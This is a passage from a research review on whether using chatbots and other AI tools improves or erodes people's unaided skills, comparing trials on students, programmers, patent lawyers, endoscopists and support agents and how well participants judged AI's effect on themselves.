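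Performance could also drop after AI is removed because people put in less effort. Someone who has just lost a helper may find the task dull, and Jo and Raghavan mention earlier evidence that people can lose motivation in this way. Two results suggest that lost effort wasn't the main problem here. In Kumar's unaided round, people listed about as many uses whichever kind of help they had received earlier. Liu's students also covered about as many categories of use on day 7 as the control group (5.7 compared with 5.8). People who had stopped trying would probably have listed fewer. Loss of effort remains a possible explanation for the word puzzle results.

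Seeing good ideas might even help people later. In a pilot study, *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026) had 62 students think of uses for objects in several short sessions. Students who first read highly original human ideas for one object were later more original with other objects than students who first read GPT-4's ideas. All the students did the later work with a partner rather than alone, and the researchers describe the result as exploratory. Students were also about as original when paired with GPT-4 as when paired with another student. Any after-effects of AI on creativity may depend on how good its ideas are, and a model with more original ones could leave people better off.

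Most of the evidence on unaided creativity comes from studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced with more capable models. It is hard to say whether the newer models would have better or worse effects. They offer more varied ideas, which should reduce the narrowing, but they are also good enough that people may hand over more of the work and get less practice than Liu's students did.

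Sample size is easier to fix. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations would be small for any one person but important if it affected hundreds of millions of users. A simple two-group experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that size. Liu and colleagues had about 30, and Kumar and colleagues had between 150 and 215.

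## Students and programmers tested after the AI was taken away

Researchers who took AI away from people doing creative tasks found little clear harm from having used it. Trials of learning and reasoning have found larger effects, both gains and losses. Several also asked people how much they thought they had learned, so their answers can be compared with their scores on tests taken without AI.

### Thirty-five minutes of study

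In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR). The students had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words. Those randomly assigned to the AI group had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their computers, while the control group had only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. The recruitment posters called the project a study on learning and didn't mention AI, so they were unlikely to attract people with strong views about AI.

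Straight afterwards, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions without AI, notes or the internet. About a week later, they returned for a second session, where they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, both without help. They hadn't been told about either task in advance.

| | Control group's score | Effect of AI access | In standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
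| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | +7.2 points | +0.28 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | +0.21 | −0.01 to 0.44 |

The first gain is only about a third of a question out of five, but in standard deviations it is close to the average effect of human tutoring programmes (0.29, according to Contractor and Reyes). The second gain is less certain because its range just includes zero. Both are intention-to-treat figures, so they count all the students given AI access, though only about 70% used it. If access made no difference to the rest, AI raised the first score of those who used it by about 7.2 / 0.7 ≈ 10 percentage points.

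Cheating makes the first result harder to interpret. About 11% of the students with AI access later admitted using forbidden help on the first test, compared with 1% of the control group. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Neither the supervisors nor the students reported any cheating in the second session, so the later gain is better evidence of learning, though the estimate is less precise.

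Graders who didn't know which students had used AI rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher than the other students' essays. That difference could come from ChatGPT's writing rather than the students' own. A week later, the same students wrote essays without AI, and these were rated 0.24 standard deviations higher, but that gap could be due to chance.

### Explanations and ready-made essays

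A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the students by how they had used it. This table compares each group's results with the control group's, in standard deviations:

| What ChatGPT did | First test | First essay, AI allowed | Second test | Second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained things or gave feedback (46 students) | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Wrote for the student (7 students) | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
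| Both (20 students) | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |

The seven students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Seven people are too few to show whether they ended up worse than the control group, since the true difference on the second test could plausibly be anywhere from −1.0 to +0.5. The groups also depend on who sorts the logs. A Claude model put 18 students in the writing group instead of seven.

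A more basic problem is that researchers randomised access to ChatGPT, but students chose how to use it. A student who asked for a finished essay on carbon capture may not care about the subject, and might have forgotten it within a week anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) lists several trials with this design and describes their comparisons between types of use as post hoc, meaning that researchers made them after the event.

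Researchers have to randomise the type of use as well to find out whether it matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using the same tool to learn, for example by making it withhold answers. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of those two, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

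Similarly, when Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning in college, 55% of the usable answers said that it depends on how people use it. The randomised experiments mostly support that view, although in Kumar's experiment with word puzzles, general guidance did more harm than ready-made answers.

### What the students thought they had gained

Of the students who used AI, 88% called it helpful for the task. But the task included writing an essay, so a student could truthfully say this even if she had learned nothing.

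Immediately after studying, students with AI access rated their knowledge no higher than the control group did (the difference was −0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10). They didn't feel more effective either, though they may have enjoyed the work slightly more. Yet they scored higher on the test that followed. A week later they rated their knowledge 0.2 points higher than the control group did, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so by then the ratings may have reflected the gain.

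After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had got right, and how many they would have got right in the other group. This is the copywriter's question about the counterfactual, and here the researchers had a measured answer to compare with the replies:

| | Students with AI access | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of own score | 37% | 38% |
| Estimated effect of AI access on own score | +3.0 points | +25.5 points |
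| Estimated effect of AI access on other students' scores | +11.2 points | +14.2 points |

The actual average score was 51%, and the measured effect of AI access was 3.9 points. Students with AI access therefore underestimated their scores but were about right, on average, about the difference AI had made. In the sham-AI puzzle experiment, by contrast, people judged their overall performance fairly well but misjudged the difference.

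The control group thought AI would have helped them answer about two and a half more questions out of ten correctly, over six times the measured effect. They were familiar with AI, since more than 80% of students at the college already used it. Because the groups were assigned at random, the gap between the two groups' estimates must come from what happened in the experiment. Students with AI access could remember a particular ChatGPT session and how little of it they had recalled in the test. The control group had to imagine such a session, and some may have imagined using ChatGPT during the test itself.

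But experience doesn't always correct people's estimates. METR's developers did real tasks with and without AI and still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some students with AI access were also wrong. The median estimate in that group was no effect, and the average was 3 points because some students gave higher figures. We can't tell which students were right about themselves. The measured effect is also imprecise, ranging from about 0 to 8 points, so an average estimate of 7 would also have counted as correct, though 25 would not.

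### Pupils who practised with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect among nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. They practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic. Some worked without AI, some used a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions.

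During practice, marks were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor. In the later exams, taken without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the control group, who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group.

The 17% drop is relative to the control group's marks. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, which is about 5 marks out of 100. The loss is therefore somewhat smaller than the 7-point gain they found on their own first test, even though 17% sounds larger.

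According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, pupils with the ordinary version didn't think it had made them learn less. Pupils with the tutor thought they had done much better in the exam, but they had done no better than the control group. Both groups judged the AI too favourably. Their practice marks had risen sharply, which may have misled them.

### Programmers learning a new tool

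*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. They had to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

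The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The effect size was 0.74, but with 26 people in each group the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance.

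Both groups rated how much they had learned on a seven-point scale. The AI group gave lower ratings, so the self-reports in this trial correctly showed which group had learned less. The programmers answered after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. They also rated only their own learning, without having to judge how AI had affected it, and the researchers compared the groups. The same kind of rating didn't show the gain among Contractor and Reyes's students, who rated their learning before their first test.

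Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% for the four people who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors to 86% for the two who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood it. These groups are very small, and again people had chosen for themselves how to use the assistant.

In the trial's first pilot, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after sterner warnings, about 25% still did, so Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment website and check screen recordings. Any online trial that relies on a control group not to use AI could have the same problem.

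### Ten minutes of help with fractions

The largest of these projects gave participants the shortest exposure to AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

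| | Solved, after AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers point out a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. Exclusions of all kinds removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group.

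In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The loss shrank from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. The 0.20 figure is probably the best estimate for fractions. The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and found a loss of 0.42 with 168 people.

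### Why some trials find gains and others losses

Losses are not the usual result among students. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised trials that compared students with and without AI and then tested them unaided, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This average includes the loss among Bastani's pupils but not the results for Shen and Tamkin's programmers or Liu's online volunteers, because it covers only students.

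**Study time** is one possible reason for the different results. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. Those with AI spent a little less time writing and a little more reading and searching. At home, a student can stop as soon as the work is done. Suppose she remembers 10 facts from an hour of homework, and would remember 12 from an hour with a chatbot explaining things. If she finishes in half an hour with the chatbot and stops, she remembers 6. A laboratory experiment that fixed the time at an hour would correctly find a gain of 2 facts, and a study of her homework would correctly find a loss of 4.

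Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students that fits this. The exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other students did just as well on the exam. Students who rush may differ in other ways, though. Time saved is also a poor explanation for the losses in the trials above, because Bastani's pupils had sessions of fixed length and Shen and Tamkin's programmers saved only about two minutes.

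**Giving hints instead of answers** has better support, because Bastani and colleagues randomised which kind of help pupils got. Pupils whose version of GPT-4 gave hints scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than those whose version gave answers. But the hints only prevented a loss, since they more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks the same as with no AI.

Liu and colleagues asked people in their second experiment how they had used GPT-5, and found an apparently similar pattern:

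| | People | Solved afterwards without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Said they didn't use the AI | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no AI offered | 277 | 77% |

People who ignored the AI (third row) had practised in much the same way as the control group but did 12 percentage points better. An AI sidebar they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their scores, so they were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, to begin with. The groups didn't differ reliably on the test at the start, but it had only three easy problems and would have missed a moderate difference. If such differences explain why non-users beat the control group, they may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

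The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help. The researchers therefore use a statistical model to estimate people's initial ability separately, which is sensible but weaker than assigning the help at random.

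**The delay before the test** matters because an early test can miss a loss that appears later or exaggerate one that would soon pass. Students who had ChatGPT write their essays scored above the control group on the first test but may have fallen behind a week later. Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes, as did Liu and colleagues, so neither trial shows whether the losses last.

The most important difference between these studies may be what the control group did instead of using AI. In the fraction experiments, people without AI practised exactly the skill the test would measure, and saw the correct solution after every mistake. Asking GPT-5 for the answer replaced this good training. Contractor and Reyes's control group had to search the web for information about CRISPR, and the test measured what students knew about it. Asking ChatGPT for an explanation replaced some of the searching,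 which the test didn't measure. A chatbot seems more likely to do harm when it does the part of the work that people need to practise.

That would explain most of these results, but they don't confirm it, since the trials also differ in age group, subject and model.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that results did not differ reliably by study length, type of learning task or kind of test. This doesn't settle the question, because the studies vary in so many ways at once that comparing them can easily miss real differences.

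### Losing the tool or losing the skill

A drop in scores just after the AI is removed may come from annoyance or a change in routine rather than lost ability, as Riva and colleagues note. This objection applies especially to Liu's experiments, because the AI was removed without warning and people lost nothing by giving up.

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to deal with the change in routine by also giving the control group a sidebar that later vanished. Its removal changed the screen in the same way for both groups, but hardly anyone in the control group would have missed it, because it contained solutions they had already seen. The loss was smaller than in the first experiment, but the researchers had also changed how they excluded people, so either change could be the reason.

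In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 17 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 9 points more, so skipping would explain only about half of the loss even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The proportion is similar in the other two experiments. The rest of the loss came from wrong answers, but giving up could have caused some of those too, since people who have lost interest can answer carelessly.

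Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than it did before. If so, the effect on motivation goes beyond disappointment at losing a tool and could grow with use.

A sudden withdrawal doesn't always lower scores. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI, and could earn more by doing well. People who had used AI did no worse than the control group. Less-educated people who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.24 while they had the assistant.

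Money may have kept these participants trying. They were also answering questions about a problem they had just worked on, so remembering what the assistant had told them could help, as it would not with a new fraction problem. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, only those who also put sustained effort into the task did much better afterwards. This finding agrees with the results for students who asked for explanations, and it has the same weakness, because people chose how hard to work.

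The objection is weaker for Shen and Tamkin's trial. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the programmers knew a quiz was coming, although the researchers also urged them to work as fast as possible. Both groups found the quiz about equally hard. Annoyance might lower scores, but it wouldn't obviously make the gap between the groups widest on finding faults, which the control group had practised most.

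Researchers could test the objection by repeating Liu's second experiment, but warning a random half of the participants that the AI would be taken away. They would test a random half of each group the next day instead of immediately, and pay everyone for correct answers. If the loss came from surprise or annoyance, it should be smaller among people who were warned and mostly gone by the next day. If it came from missing practice that people needed, neither the warning nor the delay would make up for it.

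## Studies that lasted months

Testing people the day after they lose the AI would show whether a drop in their scores outlasts their annoyance, but not how using a chatbot every working day for a year affects them. According to Riva and colleagues, most of the evidence on how AI affects human ability covers minutes to weeks. Even the students who took a learning test after a week had used AI for only 35 minutes, and those who took a creativity test after 30 days had used it on only five days.

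Some effects take longer to appear. A copywriter with 20 years' experience might get worse at writing slogans after two years of hardly writing any herself, but not after a fortnight of asking a chatbot. Other effects wear off. In her first month she may try odd requests because the chatbot is new, and by the sixth she may be taking the first slogan it offers, so a short study could find a benefit that doesn't last. She will also form habits, good or bad. She might learn which kinds of suggestion to reject, or stop thinking of ideas before she opens the chat.

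### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), by David Autor and colleagues, reports one of the few randomised trials to last this long. The trial followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 law firms for three months. Patent lawyers write the claims that define what a patent covers. If a claim is too narrow, competitors can copy the invention with a small change, and if it is too broad, a court may throw it out.

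The trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), sets out the plan. A computer assigned about two thirds of the lawyers to a specialised AI drafting tool, which they could use in their daily work after some training. The rest worked as usual. Soon after joining, and again three months later, everyone received an inventor's notes and drawings and had up to four hours to draft part of a patent and correct two sample drafts. Expert raters who didn't know which lawyers had used AI scored the work for legal strength, technical accuracy, clarity and other qualities.

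Riva and colleagues report that AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. After three months, the lawyers also did a redlining task (marking corrections on a draft) without AI. On this task, the benefit of earlier access to AI was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain. A junior lawyer who said "AI has made me better at drafting" would therefore probably have been right about the drafts she wrote with AI but wrong about her unaided ability, at least as measured by redlining.

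Senior lawyers may learn more because they can tell good suggestions from bad ones and work out why the good ones are good, while juniors may accept both. Juniors may also learn less because the tool does the drafting they most need to practise. Both explanations fit the earlier trials, but this result doesn't show which is right.

It also doesn't show that AI held the juniors back, since they did about as well as juniors who had worked without the tool for the same three months. But the comparison is imprecise enough that it could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. If half of the 133 lawyers were junior and the planned two-to-one split held, about 44 juniors with AI were compared with 22 without, which gives a margin of error of roughly half a standard deviation either way.

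Autor and colleagues chose at random which lawyers got the tool, so concluding that the tool caused the results takes fewer assumptions than in the other long studies. It still assumes that the two groups stayed comparable until the end and that the control group didn't use AI for three months. Because the study randomised individual lawyers rather than whole firms, a lawyer without the tool could have picked up ideas from a colleague's AI-assisted drafts, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

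Google helped to run the trial, and according to the registration, the AI group was larger partly to suit Google's "product user acquisition goals". Blind marking limits how much a sponsor's hopes can affect the scores. The researchers also planned to ask the lawyers how much the tool had changed the quality and speed of their work, and how they rated their own skill. Comparing those answers with the results of the unaided task could show whether juniors thought their skills had improved when only their drafts had.

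### Four essays in four months

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is much more famous but has weaker evidence. It divided 54 people, mostly students from universities around Boston, into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays over several months and, according to The Decoder, had 20 minutes for each. Eighteen came back for an optional fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had used no tools wrote with it.

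Electrodes on the scalp recorded participants' brain activity while they wrote their essays. The researchers then calculated connectivity, which is how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. They also analysed the wording of the essays and interviewed the participants. Teachers and an AI judge marked the essays.

Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users still had weaker connectivity than people who had practised without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt" and write that over four months the ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

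Their most striking result, which doesn't depend on brain recordings, is that minutes after the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't quote a sentence from it correctly, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have little to do with memory. *Seriously?*, a blog post critical of the study, points out that the most common request to ChatGPT was to write the essay (97 requests, against 43 for the next most common kind). People can't be expected to remember sentences they didn't write. Half of the ChatGPT group nevertheless said the essay was entirely their own.

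The claim about lasting harm rests on the fourth session, where the comparison is unfair to the former ChatGPT users. They were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times. According to the paper's summary, the former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than that group had in its first session, but lower than in its later ones. One would expect this if connectivity rises with practice at writing unaided and ChatGPT did no damage. The teachers and the AI judge also gave the former ChatGPT users' unaided essays high marks.

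Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add several objections:

- The study was too small. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but even the more usual 80% would take about 100.
- In the fourth session, people wrote about topics they had already written about, and nobody wrote on a familiar topic with their usual tool. The effects of changing tools and of repeating a topic therefore can't be separated.
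- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining clearly how they allowed for false alarms.
- The results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.
- Weaker connectivity doesn't have to mean less thinking. It could reflect a different strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation.

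They also note that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tool, which counts against the idea that any help from a tool builds up cognitive debt.

The study also tested less ChatGPT use than "four months" suggests. The ChatGPT group spent at most an hour in total on its three essays over that period, and the researchers assigned tools only for the essays. The fourth session doesn't reliably show that ChatGPT caused harm, because the few participants who returned may not have been typical of their groups, and practice and familiar topics may have affected the results.

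The researchers have since become more cautious. Their paper refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills". On the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they write instead of a need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills". They also call the study preliminary and list long-term effects on memory, creativity and writing among the questions for future research.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

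The study of doctors who found fewer adenomas after their clinics introduced AI measured something with real consequences, since finding these growths early prevents cancer. But the AI marked suspicious spots on video from a camera inside the bowel. Unlike a chatbot, it didn't explain, write or suggest ideas. Doctors might lose the skill of noticing a small bump in a moving picture in a different way, or at a different speed, than a copywriter would lose the skill of writing.

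Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at the records of 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. After the AI arrived in late 2021, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

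The AI may not have caused the drop, because the patients and working conditions also differed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause.

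Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which didn't explain the drop. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. That difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers prefer another explanation, that the doctors had become less vigilant and the AI only partly made up for it.

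They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 points. If its rate that autumn was high only by chance, it would have dropped anyway.

In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used a similar AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. These are the shares of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

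| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. But after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' results at the end were almost the same as at the start, and experienced doctors' results didn't change reliably either. The researchers conclude that neither group's skill clearly rose or fell.

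The trial had no control group, so this conclusion assumes the doctors would have stayed at the same level without AI. That is doubtful for the less experienced doctors, who had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

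Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able to see an adenoma. A copywriter who knows that her chatbot will be back tomorrow may also try less hard today, so a test on a single day without it may not show what she could do after a month without it.

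### When the AI stops working

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used software outages to study how customer-support agents performed without an AI assistant that normally suggested replies to customers. The agents kept part of their gains, and NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during outages they still did better than agents who had never had the assistant.

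Researchers have to allow for ordinary practice when they estimate how much of the gain agents kept. Suppose an agent resolves 2.0 problems an hour before she gets the assistant, 2.4 with it, and 2.3 during an outage six months later. She seems to have kept three quarters of her gain, but similar agents still waiting for the assistant improve from 2.0 to 2.1 over the same six months, just from experience.

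| | Problems an hour | Change since the start | Change beyond that of agents without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 2.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| During an outage | 2.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The assistant therefore gave her a gain of 0.3, and she has kept 0.2, or two thirds of it. Researchers could make this kind of comparison because the company introduced the assistant in stages.

The causal interpretation assumes that outages were unrelated to the difficulty of the work. If the assistant tended to fail at quiet times, when agents could take more care, or if the same fault led many customers to ask one easy question, the agents would look more skilled than they were. Outages are also short, and an agent who remembers last week's suggested replies for an afternoon may have forgotten them a month later.

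Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions most closely kept the most of their improvement. The assistant had been trained on the work of the company's best agents, and customers keep asking the same questions, so agents could learn good answers by copying them. Copying would help less in work like copywriting, where each slogan has to be new, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the warnings about people who accept whatever AI tells them. The most conscientious agents may also have been the ones who followed the suggestions, and they might have learned more with any kind of training.

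At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose at the same time.

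This comparison assumes that Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same pattern as programmers elsewhere in Europe, with no local holiday or deadline affecting their work. Even then, it is weak evidence about ability. ChatGPT was only four months old, hardly long enough for professionals to lose their coding skills, and a two-day slump looks more like people rearranging their work. The quick recovery doesn't show that they managed well without AI either, since many may have found a way to keep using it.

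*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could answer for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The study's strengths are its long record of behaviour and its use of supervised tests, which make cheating harder. Blaming ChatGPT assumes that nothing else changed for those problems at about the same time. But many schools and universities were still returning to normal after the pandemic, so a good comparison would need similar problems that AI couldn't answer.

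### Why long studies go wrong

People quit long studies, which can bias a trial in much the same way as surveying only current users. Suppose a chatbot raises the unaided scores of 30 people by 4 points and lowers those of another 30 by 4, so its average effect is zero. If 10 of the people who got worse get discouraged and quit, the average change among the remaining 50 is (30 × 4 − 20 × 4) / 50 = +0.8 points, and the chatbot appears to help. Researchers can reduce this bias by paying people well to take the final test and by inviting everyone, including those who stopped using the chatbot months ago. They can also calculate how bad the missing scores would have to be to change the conclusion.

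People also get better at tests they repeat. Someone who lists uses for a brick in January will remember some of them in June. A control group that takes the same tests allows for this if both groups learn equally from the repetition. But if practice pushes everybody close to full marks, a real difference between the groups will disappear. Using a new object each time avoids this, but a sponge may be harder than a brick. Researchers can vary the order of the objects between people, so that no object is used on only one date, and can test some people only at the end.

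Control groups also start using AI. Many of Shen and Tamkin's programmers couldn't keep to the rule against it for 35 minutes, and few people will keep to one for a year. Suppose a year of using a chatbot lowers unaided scores by 4 points. If 90% of the AI group use one, and 40% of the control group do too, the difference between the groups will be only

$$4 \times (0.90 - 0.40) = 2 \text{ points}$$

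Researchers need about four times as many participants to detect a difference half as large. People who have never used AI are also getting harder to find for a control group. A trial that asks regular users to stop can measure the effect of giving up a chatbot, but that may not be the reverse of the effect of starting to use one. Some trials avoid the problem by giving everyone AI. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess course in which all students got tips from an AI at key moments, and some could also ask for tips whenever they liked. Such a trial can show which version teaches better, but not whether either is better than learning chess without AI.

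Finally, the chatbot may change during the study. If people's work with it keeps improving over a year, they may have learned to use it well, or the company may have released a better model. Researchers can keep everyone on one model, if the company still offers it, but by the end they will be studying a tool that most people have stopped using. They can also randomly assign some participants to start later. People in their seventh month and people in their first week then use the same model on the same day, so a consistent difference between the two groups comes from experience with the chatbot rather than from a new model.

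## What the cases share, and a study that could settle the question

Few of the studies that lasted months compared what people said about themselves with what they could do. Several shorter experiments did, and so did the older research on courses, tapes and brainstorming:

| Case | What people believed | What researchers measured | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study-skills course | Their skills had improved | Grades no better than the waiting list's | Too high |
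| Mislabelled self-help tapes | Over a third noticed the improvement named on the label | No effect from the tape's content | Too high |
| Brainstorming in a group | They did better than people working alone did | Fewer ideas | Too high |
| Sham AI | They did better with it | Little or no difference | Too high |
| Developers using AI in early 2025 | AI cut their time by 20% | Tasks took 19% longer | Too high |
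| Freelancers using Copilot | 35% faster | 56% faster (21% to 89%) | About right or too low |
| Logic problems with ChatGPT | 4.9 more right answers out of 20 | About 3.5 more | Too high |
| Stories written with AI ideas | Their own stories were no better | Readers rated them higher | Perhaps too low |
| Pupils practising with ordinary GPT-4 | They had learned no less | Exam marks 17% lower | Too high |
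| Pupils practising with a GPT-4 tutor | They did much better in the exam | No difference | Too high |
| Programmers learning a new tool with AI | They learned less than the control group thought it had | Lower quiz scores | Right direction |
| Students who had AI for 35 minutes | AI raised their later score by 3.0 points | 3.9 points (0 to 8) | About right |
| Students without AI, imagining they had it | It would have added 25.5 points | 3.9 points (0 to 8) | Too high |

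Nine of these thirteen reports were too high, but that isn't a fair estimate of how often AI users exaggerate. The tapes and the sham AIs contained nothing that could help, so any reported benefit had to be too high. Of the nine reports about a working AI, five were too high. The errors also vary too much in size for a standard discount to correct them. The developers were off by 39 percentage points, and the students with AI access by about one.

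The evidence each group had may explain some of the difference. The programmers and the students with AI access had taken a test without AI shortly before they answered, so they had just seen how much they knew. The developers never saw how long the same task would have taken them without AI. But the Turkish pupils had also sat an exam without AI and still misjudged AI's effect, so taking a test doesn't always correct people's judgments.

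Anthropic's interviews and the surveys about critical thinking and creativity are missing from the table because nobody measured how AI had affected the people who answered.

### Which design answers which question

The copywriter who says that ChatGPT has made her more creative may mean that her work is better, that she can do more without the chatbot, that her ideas add variety, or that she enjoys her job more. A questionnaire is enough to test the last claim, but each of the others needs its own kind of experiment.

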